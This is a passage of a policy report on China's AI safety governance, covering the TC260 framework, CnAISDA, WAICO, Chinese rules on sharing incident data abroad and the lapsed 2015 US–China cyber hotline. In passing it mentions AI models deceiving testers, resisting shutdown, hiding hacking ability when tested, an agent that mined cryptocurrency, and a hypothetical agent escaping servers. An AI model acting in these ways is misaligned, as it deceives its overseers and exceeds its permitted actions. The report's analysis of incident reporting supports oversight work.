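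In April 2025 Xi Jinping told a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top policymaking body, that China should establish systems for "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response". The fifth principle of version 3.0 contains the same three elements in the same order. In a white paper on national security, the State Council then promised "agile governance, tiered management, and rapid, effective response" for new technologies such as AI. The framework's second principle has close equivalents of all three.

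Some of these ideas come from academic work. Xue Lan, who chairs the national expert committee on AI governance, and colleagues have argued that ordinary bureaucratic regulation cannot keep up with rapid technical change, and that officials should match their tools to the type of risk. The four stages in TC260's emergency guide follow older disaster policy, the country's Emergency Response Law.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the emergency plan that Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. That is plausible, particularly since TC260 wrote of threats to human survival in version 3.0, but the plan's list is weak evidence for it. *Anquan* is such a broad word that its appearance on the list doesn't show which emergencies officials had in mind. The 2025 documents do establish that monitoring and emergency response for AI have support at the highest level, so a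 CAC official who proposed a reporting rule could cite Xi's own words.

### The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law

The same ideas entered national law in October 2025, when the legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law. The new Article 20, which took effect on 1 January 2026, provides that the state supports AI research, training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, and "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision" (translation in Cowhig, 2026, *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*). The amendment also endorses using AI to protect networks.

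The article sets out what the state will do and does not require developers to monitor models, report incidents or give test results to officials. Zou Xuegeng, the law professor whose article Cowhig translated, still considers the provision important because it confirms in a statute principles that had been scattered across lower-ranking regulations.

Article 20 may matter most for future rules. To require AI developers to report dangerous behaviour, the CAC would need a basis in a higher-ranking legal instrument, and it could cite the article's provision that the state monitors and assesses AI risks. A company could reply that such a general sentence does not authorise a specific new duty. A clearer provision in an AI law would settle the question.

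### An early sign of binding rules, or a statement of aims

Sheehan and Singer compare the Framework to the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Both are voluntary, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and regulation much faster than the US. The best example so far is the labelling of AI-generated content. TC260 called for standards and regulations on visible and hidden labels in version 1.0, and China's labelling rules took effect less than a year later, in September 2025.

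The example is slightly weaker than it looks. The CAC published its draft labelling rules five days after version 1.0, so officials must already have been working on them. The Framework may only have announced a decision that had already been made. That hardly matters to a company trying to foresee new rules. After the first version, SESEC expected that new standards would largely follow the Framework and that future AI legislation would probably draw on it.

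The Framework can also affect companies before it becomes law. Wen says regulators can use it as a ruler to measure a company's conduct, and thinks following it may win customers' trust.

Good evidence also supports reading much of the Framework as a statement of aims. In version 1.0, TC260 recommended that China register AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach a certain threshold, and require safeguards from the design stage onwards. Officials could have used such a register to learn about powerful models before their release. More than two years later, the duty to file still depends on a service's influence over public opinion.

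Few companies publish evidence that they test for the most serious risks in the Framework. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested whether its models can copy themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it did not release the results. Companies may run more of these tests than they disclose, though the Framework does not require anyone to run them.

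Some of the text is also for foreign readers. TC260 publishes each version in both Chinese and English, and wrote the first to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. In China Daily, an expert named Hong presented version 2.0 as a way to align China with international norms. Sheehan and Singer still think its main audience is domestic, partly because TC260 released it at China's annual Cybersecurity Week and not at the United Nations meetings a week later. TC260 also released version 3.0 at Cybersecurity Week, in the eastern city of Jinan, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

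The first reading is more convincing for labels, grading and the security of agents, where TC260 has moved from general advice to rules, draft standards or detailed guidelines. The second is more convincing for loss of control, which China has included in its guidance for three years running. China has not yet required developers to tell the state when a model deceives its testers or resists shutdown. The binding rules have followed the Party's older priority of controlling content, as Sheehan and Singer observe.

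New legislation could extend reporting to failures in the laboratory. On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. The life cycle includes development and testing, which the generative AI measures do not cover if the public has no access to the model. The first box in version 3.0 already describes three kinds of behaviour that a duty to report laboratory failures might cover.

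## The China AI Safety and Development Association

Eight Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in February 2025, and it is the official counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. New legislation will take time, and foreign governments already want a contact in China with whom they can discuss models that deceive their testers or resist shutdown. CnAISDA has no visible staff of its own, but some of its members test AI models for this behaviour.

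### How it came about

The most detailed history comes from Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews. It credits a small group of "policy entrepreneurs", well-connected experts who spent years promoting the idea:

- Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. He told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people would be "eliminated" by AI if they did nothing.
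- Xue Lan heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and advises the State Council.
- Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS).
- Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks.

Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, but the model for an institute came from abroad. Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes in November 2023, during a summit that China attended at Bletchley Park in England. In June 2024, several Chinese panellists at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese institute. Would-be institutes then appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, and in September 2024 Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research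 Network".

DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists ten founding members of an international network of AI safety institutes, which met in San Francisco in November 2024. China was not a member, though individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings. It is unclear whether the organisers excluded China or China had been too slow to name an institute.

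CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Xue Lan, who chaired the event, described the association as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and the country's representative in talks with other such institutes, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025).

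### Why the Chinese name means "network"

The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". "Network" is more accurate than "Association", because the members remain separate institutions. Singer and colleagues think this structure let the government avoid choosing between the rival groups. Geopolitechs took a less favourable view after the Paris launch. It suggested that Chinese research institutions lacked unified leadership on AI safety and that the government had not decided what it wanted.

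The English name also puts "safety" before "development", reversing the order in the Chinese name. The organisers may have wanted to emphasise safety to foreigners and economic growth at home. They may have preferred "association" to avoid confusion with the international network of institutes.

### The members

| Institution | Main contribution |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | The organisational hub; policy research, testing methods and unofficial diplomacy |
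| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Model tests, policy advice and links with AI companies |
| Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory | Tests for severe risks, and research on safer models |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | AI development, and meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research on AI ethics and safety, including Zeng's |
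| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Probably coordination and a voice for industry |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research; helped organise the Paris launch |
| Peking University | Academic expertise |

Tsinghua is the centre of the network. CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at the university, and three of the four people who did most to create it work there. Two of Tsinghua's institutes specialise in international policy, while Yao's department develops safety tests.

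CCID is the least obvious member because it has little connection with AI safety. But it already coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may do similar work for CnAISDA, or balance the safety researchers by representing development interests.

None of the main offices that receive incident reports, including the CAC, the police and CNCERT, is a member of CnAISDA, and neither is TC260. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a review that the think tank IAPS wrote before CnAISDA existed, recommended TC260 as the best Chinese partner for foreign institutes on safety standards. A foreign institute that wants to discuss those standards with TC260, which writes them, still has to approach it separately.

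### Links to ministries

CnAISDA's clearest institutional link is with MIIT, which oversees CAICT and CCID. The state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, has also shown support. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs one of its centres, said several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, this was the first time an official had publicly confirmed the government's backing.

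CnAISDA's support does not by itself give it legal authority. DigiChina found no clear sign that CnAISDA was a government office, although the state supervises all its members. CnAISDA's leaders can reach senior officials through their own positions, but the CAC has no known arrangement to share incident reports with them. If a foreign institute asked about a data leak at a Chinese AI company, CnAISDA would probably have to ask the CAC, MIIT or the company.

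### What it does

CnAISDA's main function is to represent China abroad. Before it existed, foreign institutes had to guess which of several Chinese organisations to invite to a meeting, but CnAISDA is now the official choice. It also lets Chinese experts discuss severe AI risks with other institutes outside the United Nations, the forum Beijing normally prefers.

The association's members do the research. In July 2025 the Shanghai laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models, with warning indicators and limits for dangers including cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, deception and self-replication. In an accompanying report, the researchers tested 18 models against these indicators and limits. Published research like this is one of the few ways officials and foreigners can learn about deceptive models.

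The association's members also test models. CAICT rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu in July 2025, placing two at high risk, nine at medium, three at low and one in a "controllable" category. But it anonymized most of the reported results, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. A foreign institute can therefore learn that some Chinese models did badly without always knowing which ones. In February 2026 CAICT expanded its safety benchmark to include frontier risks, AI Safety in China reported.

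Advice to government is the hardest function to assess. Xue advised the State Council before CnAISDA existed, and CAICT has long advised MIIT. Singer and colleagues see Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 for AI monitoring, early warning and emergency response as a sign that CnAISDA may be influencing China's leaders. The timing is consistent with this, but many other experts and agencies were making similar proposals, and CnAISDA does not appear to have published any formal recommendations to the government.

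### Staff, money and powers

In mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no dedicated staff, research teams or budget. Later that year, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, by the same three Carnegie authors in AI Frontiers, found little change and noted that CnAISDA did not even have a website in Chinese. There is no public evidence of a change since then, though its members could be lending it people and money.

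The table compares the association with the British and American institutes as they were in mid-2025. Both institutes had recently changed their names, Britain's to the AI Security Institute and America's to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

| | CnAISDA | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Network of existing institutions | Government body | Government body |
| Staff | None of its own | More than 100 full-time | Its own government staff |
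| Budget | None of its own | About £50 million (US$68 million) a year | Government funding |
| Power to compel companies | None | None; companies cooperate voluntarily | None; companies cooperate voluntarily |
| Access to company models | Only through its members | Yes, including some unreleased models | Yes, including some unreleased models |
| Compulsory incident reports | None | None | None |

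None of the three could force a company to disclose an incident. The Western institutes had a better chance of discovering problems themselves, because their engineers tested some models before release. CnAISDA's members can download and test the many Chinese models that developers publish openly, and some companies cooperate with CAICT's tests, probably because a good score helps them win customers. But there is no public sign that CnAISDA has a right to see unreleased models.

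CnAISDA's closest thing to a channel for incident reports is its member CAICT, which built MIIT's database of flaws in AI products. CAICT therefore handles some information that a foreign institute might want. But it collects the flaw reports for MIIT, and its membership of CnAISDA does not entitle the other seven members to see them.

### Events and foreign contacts in 2025 and 2026

At the Paris launch, CnAISDA presented a document with six proposals for international cooperation. They include sharing information about safety standards, regulation and research, and setting up expert panels to identify risks worldwide.

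The third proposal differs between the two languages. The English text calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text calls for early warning (预警) about such systems and does not mention thresholds. A threshold could be a test score agreed in advance, while an early warning is closer to an alert from one country to another. Diplomats discussing an incident channel would find more support in the Chinese version, although neither specifies who would warn whom.

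In July 2025 CnAISDA organised a three-hour session on development and safety at the World AI Conference. It was the conference's first main session to focus explicitly on AI safety. CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could use advanced AI to help make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An updated set of companies' voluntary safety commitments was also released at the session.

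On 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door workshop in Shanghai on testing, standards and cooperation. More than 70 people took part, including delegates from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) summarises the presentations. Yao described the risks of misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion". He argued that shared standards and repeatable tests would help build trust. A researcher from the Shanghai laboratory presented a method for rating how well developed an organisation's safety practices are. The summary mentions no agreement to test models together or exchange incident reports.

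CnAISDA's leaders have more extensive foreign contacts of their own. In April 2026 Yao and other leading scientists met at the Royal Society in London for the fifth dialogue in a series that began in 2023. The Safe AI Forum and an Oxford University institute organised the meeting. The scientists warned in a joint statement that groups with limited technical skills could within a year acquire some of the cyberattack methods that states use, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). CnAISDA can draw on such relationships, but it did not create them, and they would probably continue without it.

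### How much it matters

Singer and colleagues call CnAISDA's emergence a "pivotal moment" for China's governance of the most advanced AI. They argue that it gave experts who are sincerely worried about catastrophic risks an official platform, and showed that Beijing was willing to discuss those risks. They also expect large obstacles at home. The leadership's immediate priority is economic growth, and it may have supported CnAISDA mainly to secure a place in international discussions.

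Their paper proposed the 2025 World AI Conference as an early test of CnAISDA's domestic influence. CnAISDA got a prominent session there and public confirmation of government support, but the companies' promises remained voluntary. A later article by the same authors concluded that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action on global risks.

Xi's speech at the 2026 conference gives the optimists somewhat better evidence. It contained his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech. The *Forum* also expresses doubt that Chinese leaders worry about models' goals the way foreign safety researchers do. The speech does not show that CnAISDA caused the change.

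In February 2025 Geopolitechs described CnAISDA as a loose network without a secretariat or executive body, and thought the association was unlikely to test models itself in the near future. That prediction has held up well. In September 2025 Geopolitechs expected a new international organisation to replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

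The new body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Its members are states, whereas CnAISDA is a group of Chinese institutions. Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Eight more countries soon joined.

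WAICO has a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists three priorities for WAICO: helping developing countries build AI skills and capacity, matching countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the United Nations' work on AI. None of them involves collecting incident reports. WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance after the eight additional countries joined.

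China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) cites the Chinese business magazine Caixin, which describes WAICO as an effort to shape AI governance outside the UN system. WAICO is legally independent of the UN, but its agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. China appears to want an organisation that it can lead and that still has the UN's approval.

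The third version of the Framework, part of China's official guidance on AI safety, names WAICO as a platform for international coordination. But coordinating rules and standards is different from warning another country about a dangerous model.

WAICO has become the more prominent of the two, as Geopolitechs predicted. It has a treaty, 37 member states and Xi's personal support, but it has not replaced CnAISDA. Two days after the signing, CnAISDA held its Shanghai workshop, and the official summary still described CnAISDA as China's representative in exchanges with foreign safety institutes.

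China might want both WAICO and CnAISDA partly because, for now, WAICO is mainly useful for reaching developing countries and CnAISDA for reaching safety researchers in richer ones. Of the ten founding members of the international network of safety institutes, only Kenya is on SESEC's list of WAICO members. The United States, Britain, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Singapore are all absent, so WAICO is a poor place to discuss test results with most of the institutes that produce them. That could change, because any state can join WAICO and its council can admit observers and set up working groups.

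### Interpreter, host or point of contact

CnAISDA would be a poor point of contact in an emergency. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company's servers at 03:00 and began attacking foreign networks, another government would need to reach someone on duty who could contact the company and senior officials. CnAISDA has a university telephone number, which is adequate for arranging a workshop, but it has no known emergency desk and no authority to order anyone to act. Governments are also discussing the US–China channel at a much higher level. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports on talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng.

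The association is better suited to hosting meetings, though it can hardly be neutral while it claims to represent China. Tsinghua's institutes have the most experience. CISS and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since October 2019, according to CISS's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026). In July 2025, CISS and Xue's institute also helped host a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, with Carnegie and two Oxford groups among the partners. Foreign participants may speak more freely if a foreign institution co-hosts such meetings.

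CnAISDA is best suited to be a technical interpreter. If the American institute warned China that a widely used model hides its hacking ability when it detects a test, officials at the CAC might not know how serious this is or whether Chinese models do the same. Researchers at the Shanghai laboratory could repeat the test on Chinese models and explain the results. They have already used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, which should make comparisons easier. CnAISDA's experts could also explain to the Americans what a Chinese count of *anquan* incidents includes. CISS and Brookings have each published three reports on AI terminology, so some of this work has begun.

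The official talks may increase demand for such help. Bessent said in November 2026 that the US–China dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. Several CnAISDA members have worked on testing methods for years, and diplomats on both sides will need people who can judge whether two tests measure the same thing.

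Two of the members would make American officials cautious. The United States put BAAI on its Entity List in March 2025, restricting technology exports to it. The listing does not ban conversations with BAAI, but American researchers may be unsure how much technical detail they can discuss. CAICT raises a separate concern because it works for MIIT, which passes reports of software flaws to other agencies. A foreign developer might be willing to tell CAICT that a model had escaped its test environment, but would have good reason to withhold exactly how the model escaped until the developer had fixed the problem.

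## What Chinese law and practice allow to be shared abroad

Chinese companies face several legal limits on telling foreigners about an incident or a software flaw, but the government faces far fewer because its own agencies grant most of the permissions. Whether it shares information with another government therefore depends mainly on politics. The hotline that China and the United States set up after 2015 is the best evidence of how sharing that depends on politics can fail.

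### What companies may not send

Article 9 of the 2021 vulnerability regulations bars people and organisations that find, collect or publish software flaws from giving undisclosed details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. A researcher in Hangzhou who finds a flaw in an American company's AI agent may tell that company but not the US government. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021) lists fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about US$1,400 to US$14,000) for those who refuse to correct a violation or cause serious harm. Authorities can also revoke a business licence, which would hurt a security company far more. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a guide for lawyers, still lists the regulations as current.

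The ban on sharing a flaw abroad ends once the flaw is public. A researcher who wants to warn people before a fix exists can assess the flaw with the product's maker and report it to MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, which then handle publication. A public notice may be the simplest lawful way to warn several countries at once, although attackers can read it too.

Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) bars anyone from giving data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval from the "competent authorities". Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law has the same rule for personal information, according to Prighter's *Rules for Cross-border Provision of Personal Information*. If the FBI asked the Hangzhou company for a suspected hacker's conversations with its homework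 chatbot, the company would need approval before sharing them. It might have trouble finding out whom to ask, because the Data Security Law does not identify the authority (Gibson Dunn, 2021).

A company that gives data to the FBI without approval risks a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million yuan (about US$700,000) if the consequences are serious. The maximum fine for refusing to give data to China's police or state security agencies is 500,000 yuan.

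A technical note to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation might not need approval under Article 36, because the center tests AI models and is not a law enforcement body. The company would still have to check whether the note contained "important data", the legal category for sensitive information. Under Article 31, exports of important data must follow separate rules, which normally require a CAC security assessment. The maximum fine for breaking these rules is 10 million yuan.

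The legislature revised the Law on Guarding State Secrets in February 2024. Article 2, in JETRO's Japanese translation, defines a state secret as a matter concerning national security and interests that officials have designated through a legal procedure and that only a limited group may know for a set period. The revision also added "work secrets" to the law. Article 64 defines these as matters that a state body produces or obtains in its work that are not state secrets but would do some harm if disclosed. The body must protect them under separate rules. A company's incident report could therefore become a work secret once it reaches a provincial cyberspace office, even if nobody classifies it.

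The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, poses the greatest risk to individuals. Article 4 defines espionage to include colluding with a foreign organisation to illegally provide documents or data that concern national security and interests, even if they are not state secrets. The phrase "national security and interests" has no clear limits. An engineer who sent a foreign government details of an attack on a Chinese power company could face an espionage investigation, while a message about a chatbot's arithmetic errors would probably carry little risk.

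Incidents involving state secrets follow a separate route under Article 13 of the Incident Reporting Measures, so even if a foreign government received every report in the CAC's ordinary system, it might learn nothing about an attack on a classified network.

None of these rules specifically covers a model's behaviour. If an unreleased model deceives its testers, the laboratory can probably describe the finding to foreigners as long as the description contains no important data, secrets or undisclosed software flaws. The team behind ROME, an Alibaba agent that mined cryptocurrency, did much the same by publishing its paper.

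### What the state can authorise

Most of the limits on companies are requirements to get the state's permission. The state can give that permission or make the disclosure itself.

| Rule | What a company must do | What the state can do |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability regulations, Article 9 | Tell nobody abroad except the maker until the flaw is public | Publish the flaw |
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Get approval before giving data to foreign police or courts | Approve the request or answer it directly |
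| State secrets law, Articles 2 and 64 | Protect any state secrets it holds | Declassify the information, or release it through official procedures |
| Counter-Espionage Law, Article 4 | Avoid illegally providing security-related data | Authorise the disclosure, so that it is no longer illegal |
| Incident Reporting Measures, Article 13 | Report incidents involving state secrets separately | Decide whether to tell another government |

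Article 38 of the Data Security Law also requires state bodies to keep confidential the personal information and trade secrets they learn in their work. The CAC could probably warn another government that a widely used model had a dangerous fault, but it would find it harder to justify handing over the developer's full report, with customers' names and details of how the model works.

If an AI incident is also a suspected crime, Article 36 requires Chinese authorities to handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. China and the United States have a mutual legal assistance agreement. There appears to be no specific procedure for AI failures that don't involve a suspected crime. Article 6 of the State Council's regulations on network data security, *网络数据安全管理条例*, commits the state to promoting international exchange and cooperation, which would give officials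 general support but no instructions.

Officials can be punished for disclosing too much but are unlikely to be punished for declining a foreign request. Provincial officers will therefore probably wait for orders from Beijing, even if the law allows them to share information.

### What CNCERT already exchanges

CNCERT, the national response team, has the most routine contact with foreigners. It belongs to the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a worldwide network, and helped found APCERT, a similar network for the Asia-Pacific region. Members know whom to contact in other countries and hold drills together. CNCERT also partners directly with more than 250 organisations in about 80 countries and regions.

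Most of these exchanges are narrow. If a fake website aimed at customers of a Japanese bank runs on a server in Shanghai, Japan's response team can send CNCERT the address and ask for help taking the site down. CNCERT does not need to know how the team found the site or which other criminals it is watching.

CNCERT publishes regular bulletins and longer reports, some in English. They typically count infected computers, altered or fake websites, and new software flaws. Foreign experts can follow trends in these figures, but the categories do not show which incidents involved AI, and the totals rarely give engineers enough detail to prevent similar incidents.

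Response teams have some protection from the rivalry between their governments. In 2015, a United Nations group of experts that included China and the United States accepted a norm against attacking another country's response teams in peacetime, according to Segal's *U.S. Responses to the China Cyber Challenge* (2022).

### The 2015 agreement

China and the United States began formal talks on cyberspace in 2013. According to RAND, China broke them off in 2014 after US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In the summer of 2015, the US government was preparing sanctions over the theft of trade secrets, which would have overshadowed Xi Jinping's first summit in Washington. Beijing sent a senior Party official, Meng Jianzhu, to negotiate.

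Presidents Obama and Xi announced the result in September 2015. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) lists the main promises:

- Each country would respond promptly to the other's requests for information and help concerning malicious cyber activity. It would also cooperate with investigations, as far as its own laws allowed, and report the results where appropriate.
- Neither government would carry out or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to benefit its companies.
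- Senior officials would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side was answering requests.
- A hotline would let officials escalate problems that arose over those requests.

The Ministry of Public Security became the main contact on the Chinese side. The Ministry of State Security, the justice ministry and the internet regulator also took part. The US attorney general and secretary of homeland security led the American side.

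The hotline began as a way to complain about slow or poor responses in cybercrime cases. CyberScoop's *U.S. moves ahead on anti-cybercrime cooperation with Chinese* (2016) noted that the hotline was not primarily for emergencies and that the agreement did not cover spying for national security. Excluding such spying made an agreement easier to reach, but it left out much of the hacking that each government most feared.

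### How officials used the hotline

The hotline took more than a year to set up. In December 2015 officials agreed on guidelines for making and answering requests but left the hotline's scope and procedures for later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015). They settled those details in June 2016, after a joint exercise in April, and planned to test the line before September, according to the department's *Second U.S.-China Cybercrime and Related Issues High Level Joint Dialogue* (2016). Progress was modest; Dark Reading's *US, China Agree To Set Up A Cyber Hotline* listed a set of temporary e-mail addresses among the June meeting's main achievements.

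Both sides welcomed the hotline's launch in December 2016 and planned regular exchanges of malicious internet addresses, samples of harmful software and technical analysis, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016). Each would tell the other whether the information had been useful. For attacks on critical infrastructure, they intended to provide "timely assistance".

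There appears to be no public record of a call on the hotline during a real emergency. Officials agreed to "continue to use" it and to review its use routinely, so it probably carried some messages. But neither government has published how many there were, what they concerned or how long replies took, so outsiders cannot confirm that the hotline worked.

In October 2017, the Trump administration replaced the meetings with a Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017) reaffirmed the 2015 promises and described the hotline more broadly, as a channel for urgent issues in significant cybersecurity incidents. The two sides hoped to meet again in 2018 to measure progress.

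### Why the arrangement lapsed

That second meeting does not appear to have happened. In October 2018, just after China cancelled separate security talks, The Diplomat wrote in *Another US-China Dialogue Bites the Dust* (2018) that it was hard to imagine another round of the cybersecurity dialogue. Neither government seems to have announced the hotline's end. Without the meetings, officials no longer had a regular occasion to review its use or fix its problems.

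The promise on trade secrets had begun to fail by then. The security company FireEye did count fewer network break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked, down from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016. But much of the fall came before the agreement, and hackers may have become harder to detect or chosen other targets. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* (2016) cites a report by the security company Kaspersky that Chinese hacking of Russian defence, nuclear and aviation industries nearly tripled in early 2016.

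In November 2017, American participants in a semi-official dialogue warned the Chinese side about "backsliding" (Segal 2017, *An Update on U.S.-China Cybersecurity Relations*). In 2018, the US trade office accused China of breaking the 2015 agreement on espionage, in a report that helped justify new tariffs. The State Department said more cautiously that it was "monitoring" China's compliance (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*).

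Segal offers two explanations for the return of commercial hacking. China may never have meant to stop, and may have used the agreement to win diplomatic credit while it moved the work from the army to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security. Or it may have stopped for a time, then seen little reason to keep refraining as the US imposed tariffs, restricted Chinese investment and blocked sales of sensitive technology. The explanations are compatible, and public evidence is not enough to show how much each contributed.

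In either case, the hotline depended too heavily on the wider relationship between the two countries. Segal says Washington wanted the cyber talks more than Beijing did, and Beijing offered or withdrew them depending on how relations stood. China had treated military contacts the same way, cutting them off for nearly a year in 2010 over an American arms sale to Taiwan. CNCERT has kept up its lower-level exchanges for much longer and was still handling incidents with foreign response teams in 2025. The unofficial dialogue also continued for a time after the official one stalled.

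### What an incident report can reveal

Governments have practical reasons to keep incident reports to themselves, even when they want to cooperate. For example, the technical details that Chinese operators must report can help attackers as well as defenders.

Suppose intruders enter a Chinese power company through an unfixed flaw in its control software. If China sent the report to the US, American engineers could protect their own power stations, but American military hackers could also learn which Chinese power stations were still vulnerable. The US has the same worry about sharing its own reports with China, especially since flaws reported to MIIT may reach Chinese intelligence agencies.

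A warning can also expose the sender's sources. If American officials told Beijing that an AI agent on a particular Chinese server was attacking foreign networks, Chinese investigators might work out how the Americans were watching that server. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a joint American and Chinese study, adds that a government may keep an attack secret so that it can track the hackers or feed them false information.

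AI incident reports are also hard to share because an exact account of how a model escaped its test environment may help someone else build a model that can do the same. If the model was part of a military or intelligence project, the report could reveal an offensive tool that the government has never acknowledged. Neither government is likely to share such a report in full, but either could still warn that an escape had occurred and describe how to contain it.

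### Accusations on both sides

Each government would have to share this information with a country it accuses of hacking. In March 2025 the US charged two officers of the Ministry of Public Security with hacking offences, according to *Sanctions On China-Based Hacker And Data Broker* (Bruce, 2025). That ministry had led the Chinese side of the 2015 arrangement, so if American officials revived the arrangement, they would be asking the ministry for help while seeking to arrest two of its officers.

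China now makes detailed accusations of cyberattacks too. In December 2024 CNCERT blamed a suspected US intelligence agency for attacks on two Chinese technology organisations. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the US National Security Agency of attacking the centre that keeps China's standard time, and CNCERT published a technical report on the case. CNCERT, which foreign engineers contact about fake websites, therefore also supplies evidence for China's accusations against the United States.

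The two countries also disagree about which hacking is legitimate. American officials generally accept that governments spy on each other, but object to stealing from companies for commercial gain. After the theft of US government personnel records, for which China was the leading suspect, the US intelligence chief James Clapper said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese". Segal finds that Chinese officials never seem to have embraced the distinction between government spying and commercial theft, and that they often call American complaints hypocritical.

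### Why Beijing considers sharing one-sided

Lu Chuanying, a Chinese scholar who helped lead the joint study, explains why public accusations make Beijing reluctant to cooperate. The US can use information that China cannot check, from the many internet companies on US territory, and often withholds part of its evidence to protect its sources. Beijing believes Washington expects explanations without showing its proof, and uses the accusations to damage China's reputation or prepare for sanctions. Lu also argues that the US wants to restrict Chinese hacking while keeping its own freedom to hack. China has said it would sign a binding agreement against mutual cyberattacks, but believes Washington is unwilling.

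Export controls strengthen this sense of unfairness. Chinese officials can ask why they should help protect American systems while the US denies Chinese companies advanced chips, and TC260 lists such controls among the risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework. Controls have also disrupted security cooperation directly. In 2019 FIRST, a network for sharing security warnings, temporarily suspended the Chinese company Huawei, one of the world's largest makers of telecommunications equipment, because of American export restrictions.

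American officials have their own complaints about reciprocity. In 2014 the Pentagon briefed Chinese officers on its doctrine for offensive cyber operations, hoping to show restraint, but the Chinese army gave no briefing in return. The army usually sent officers from its foreign affairs office to cyber talks rather than people who ran operations. Americans also argue that the Chinese government watches its networks closely enough to know whether an accusation is true.

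The Chinese complaint about evidence is reasonable, although it is somewhat weaker now because China has become better at investigating and publicising attacks since 2022. The argument about export controls explains Beijing's reluctance better than it justifies withholding urgent warnings, because a Chinese hospital benefits from learning about a dangerous AI agent whether or not China can buy American chips.

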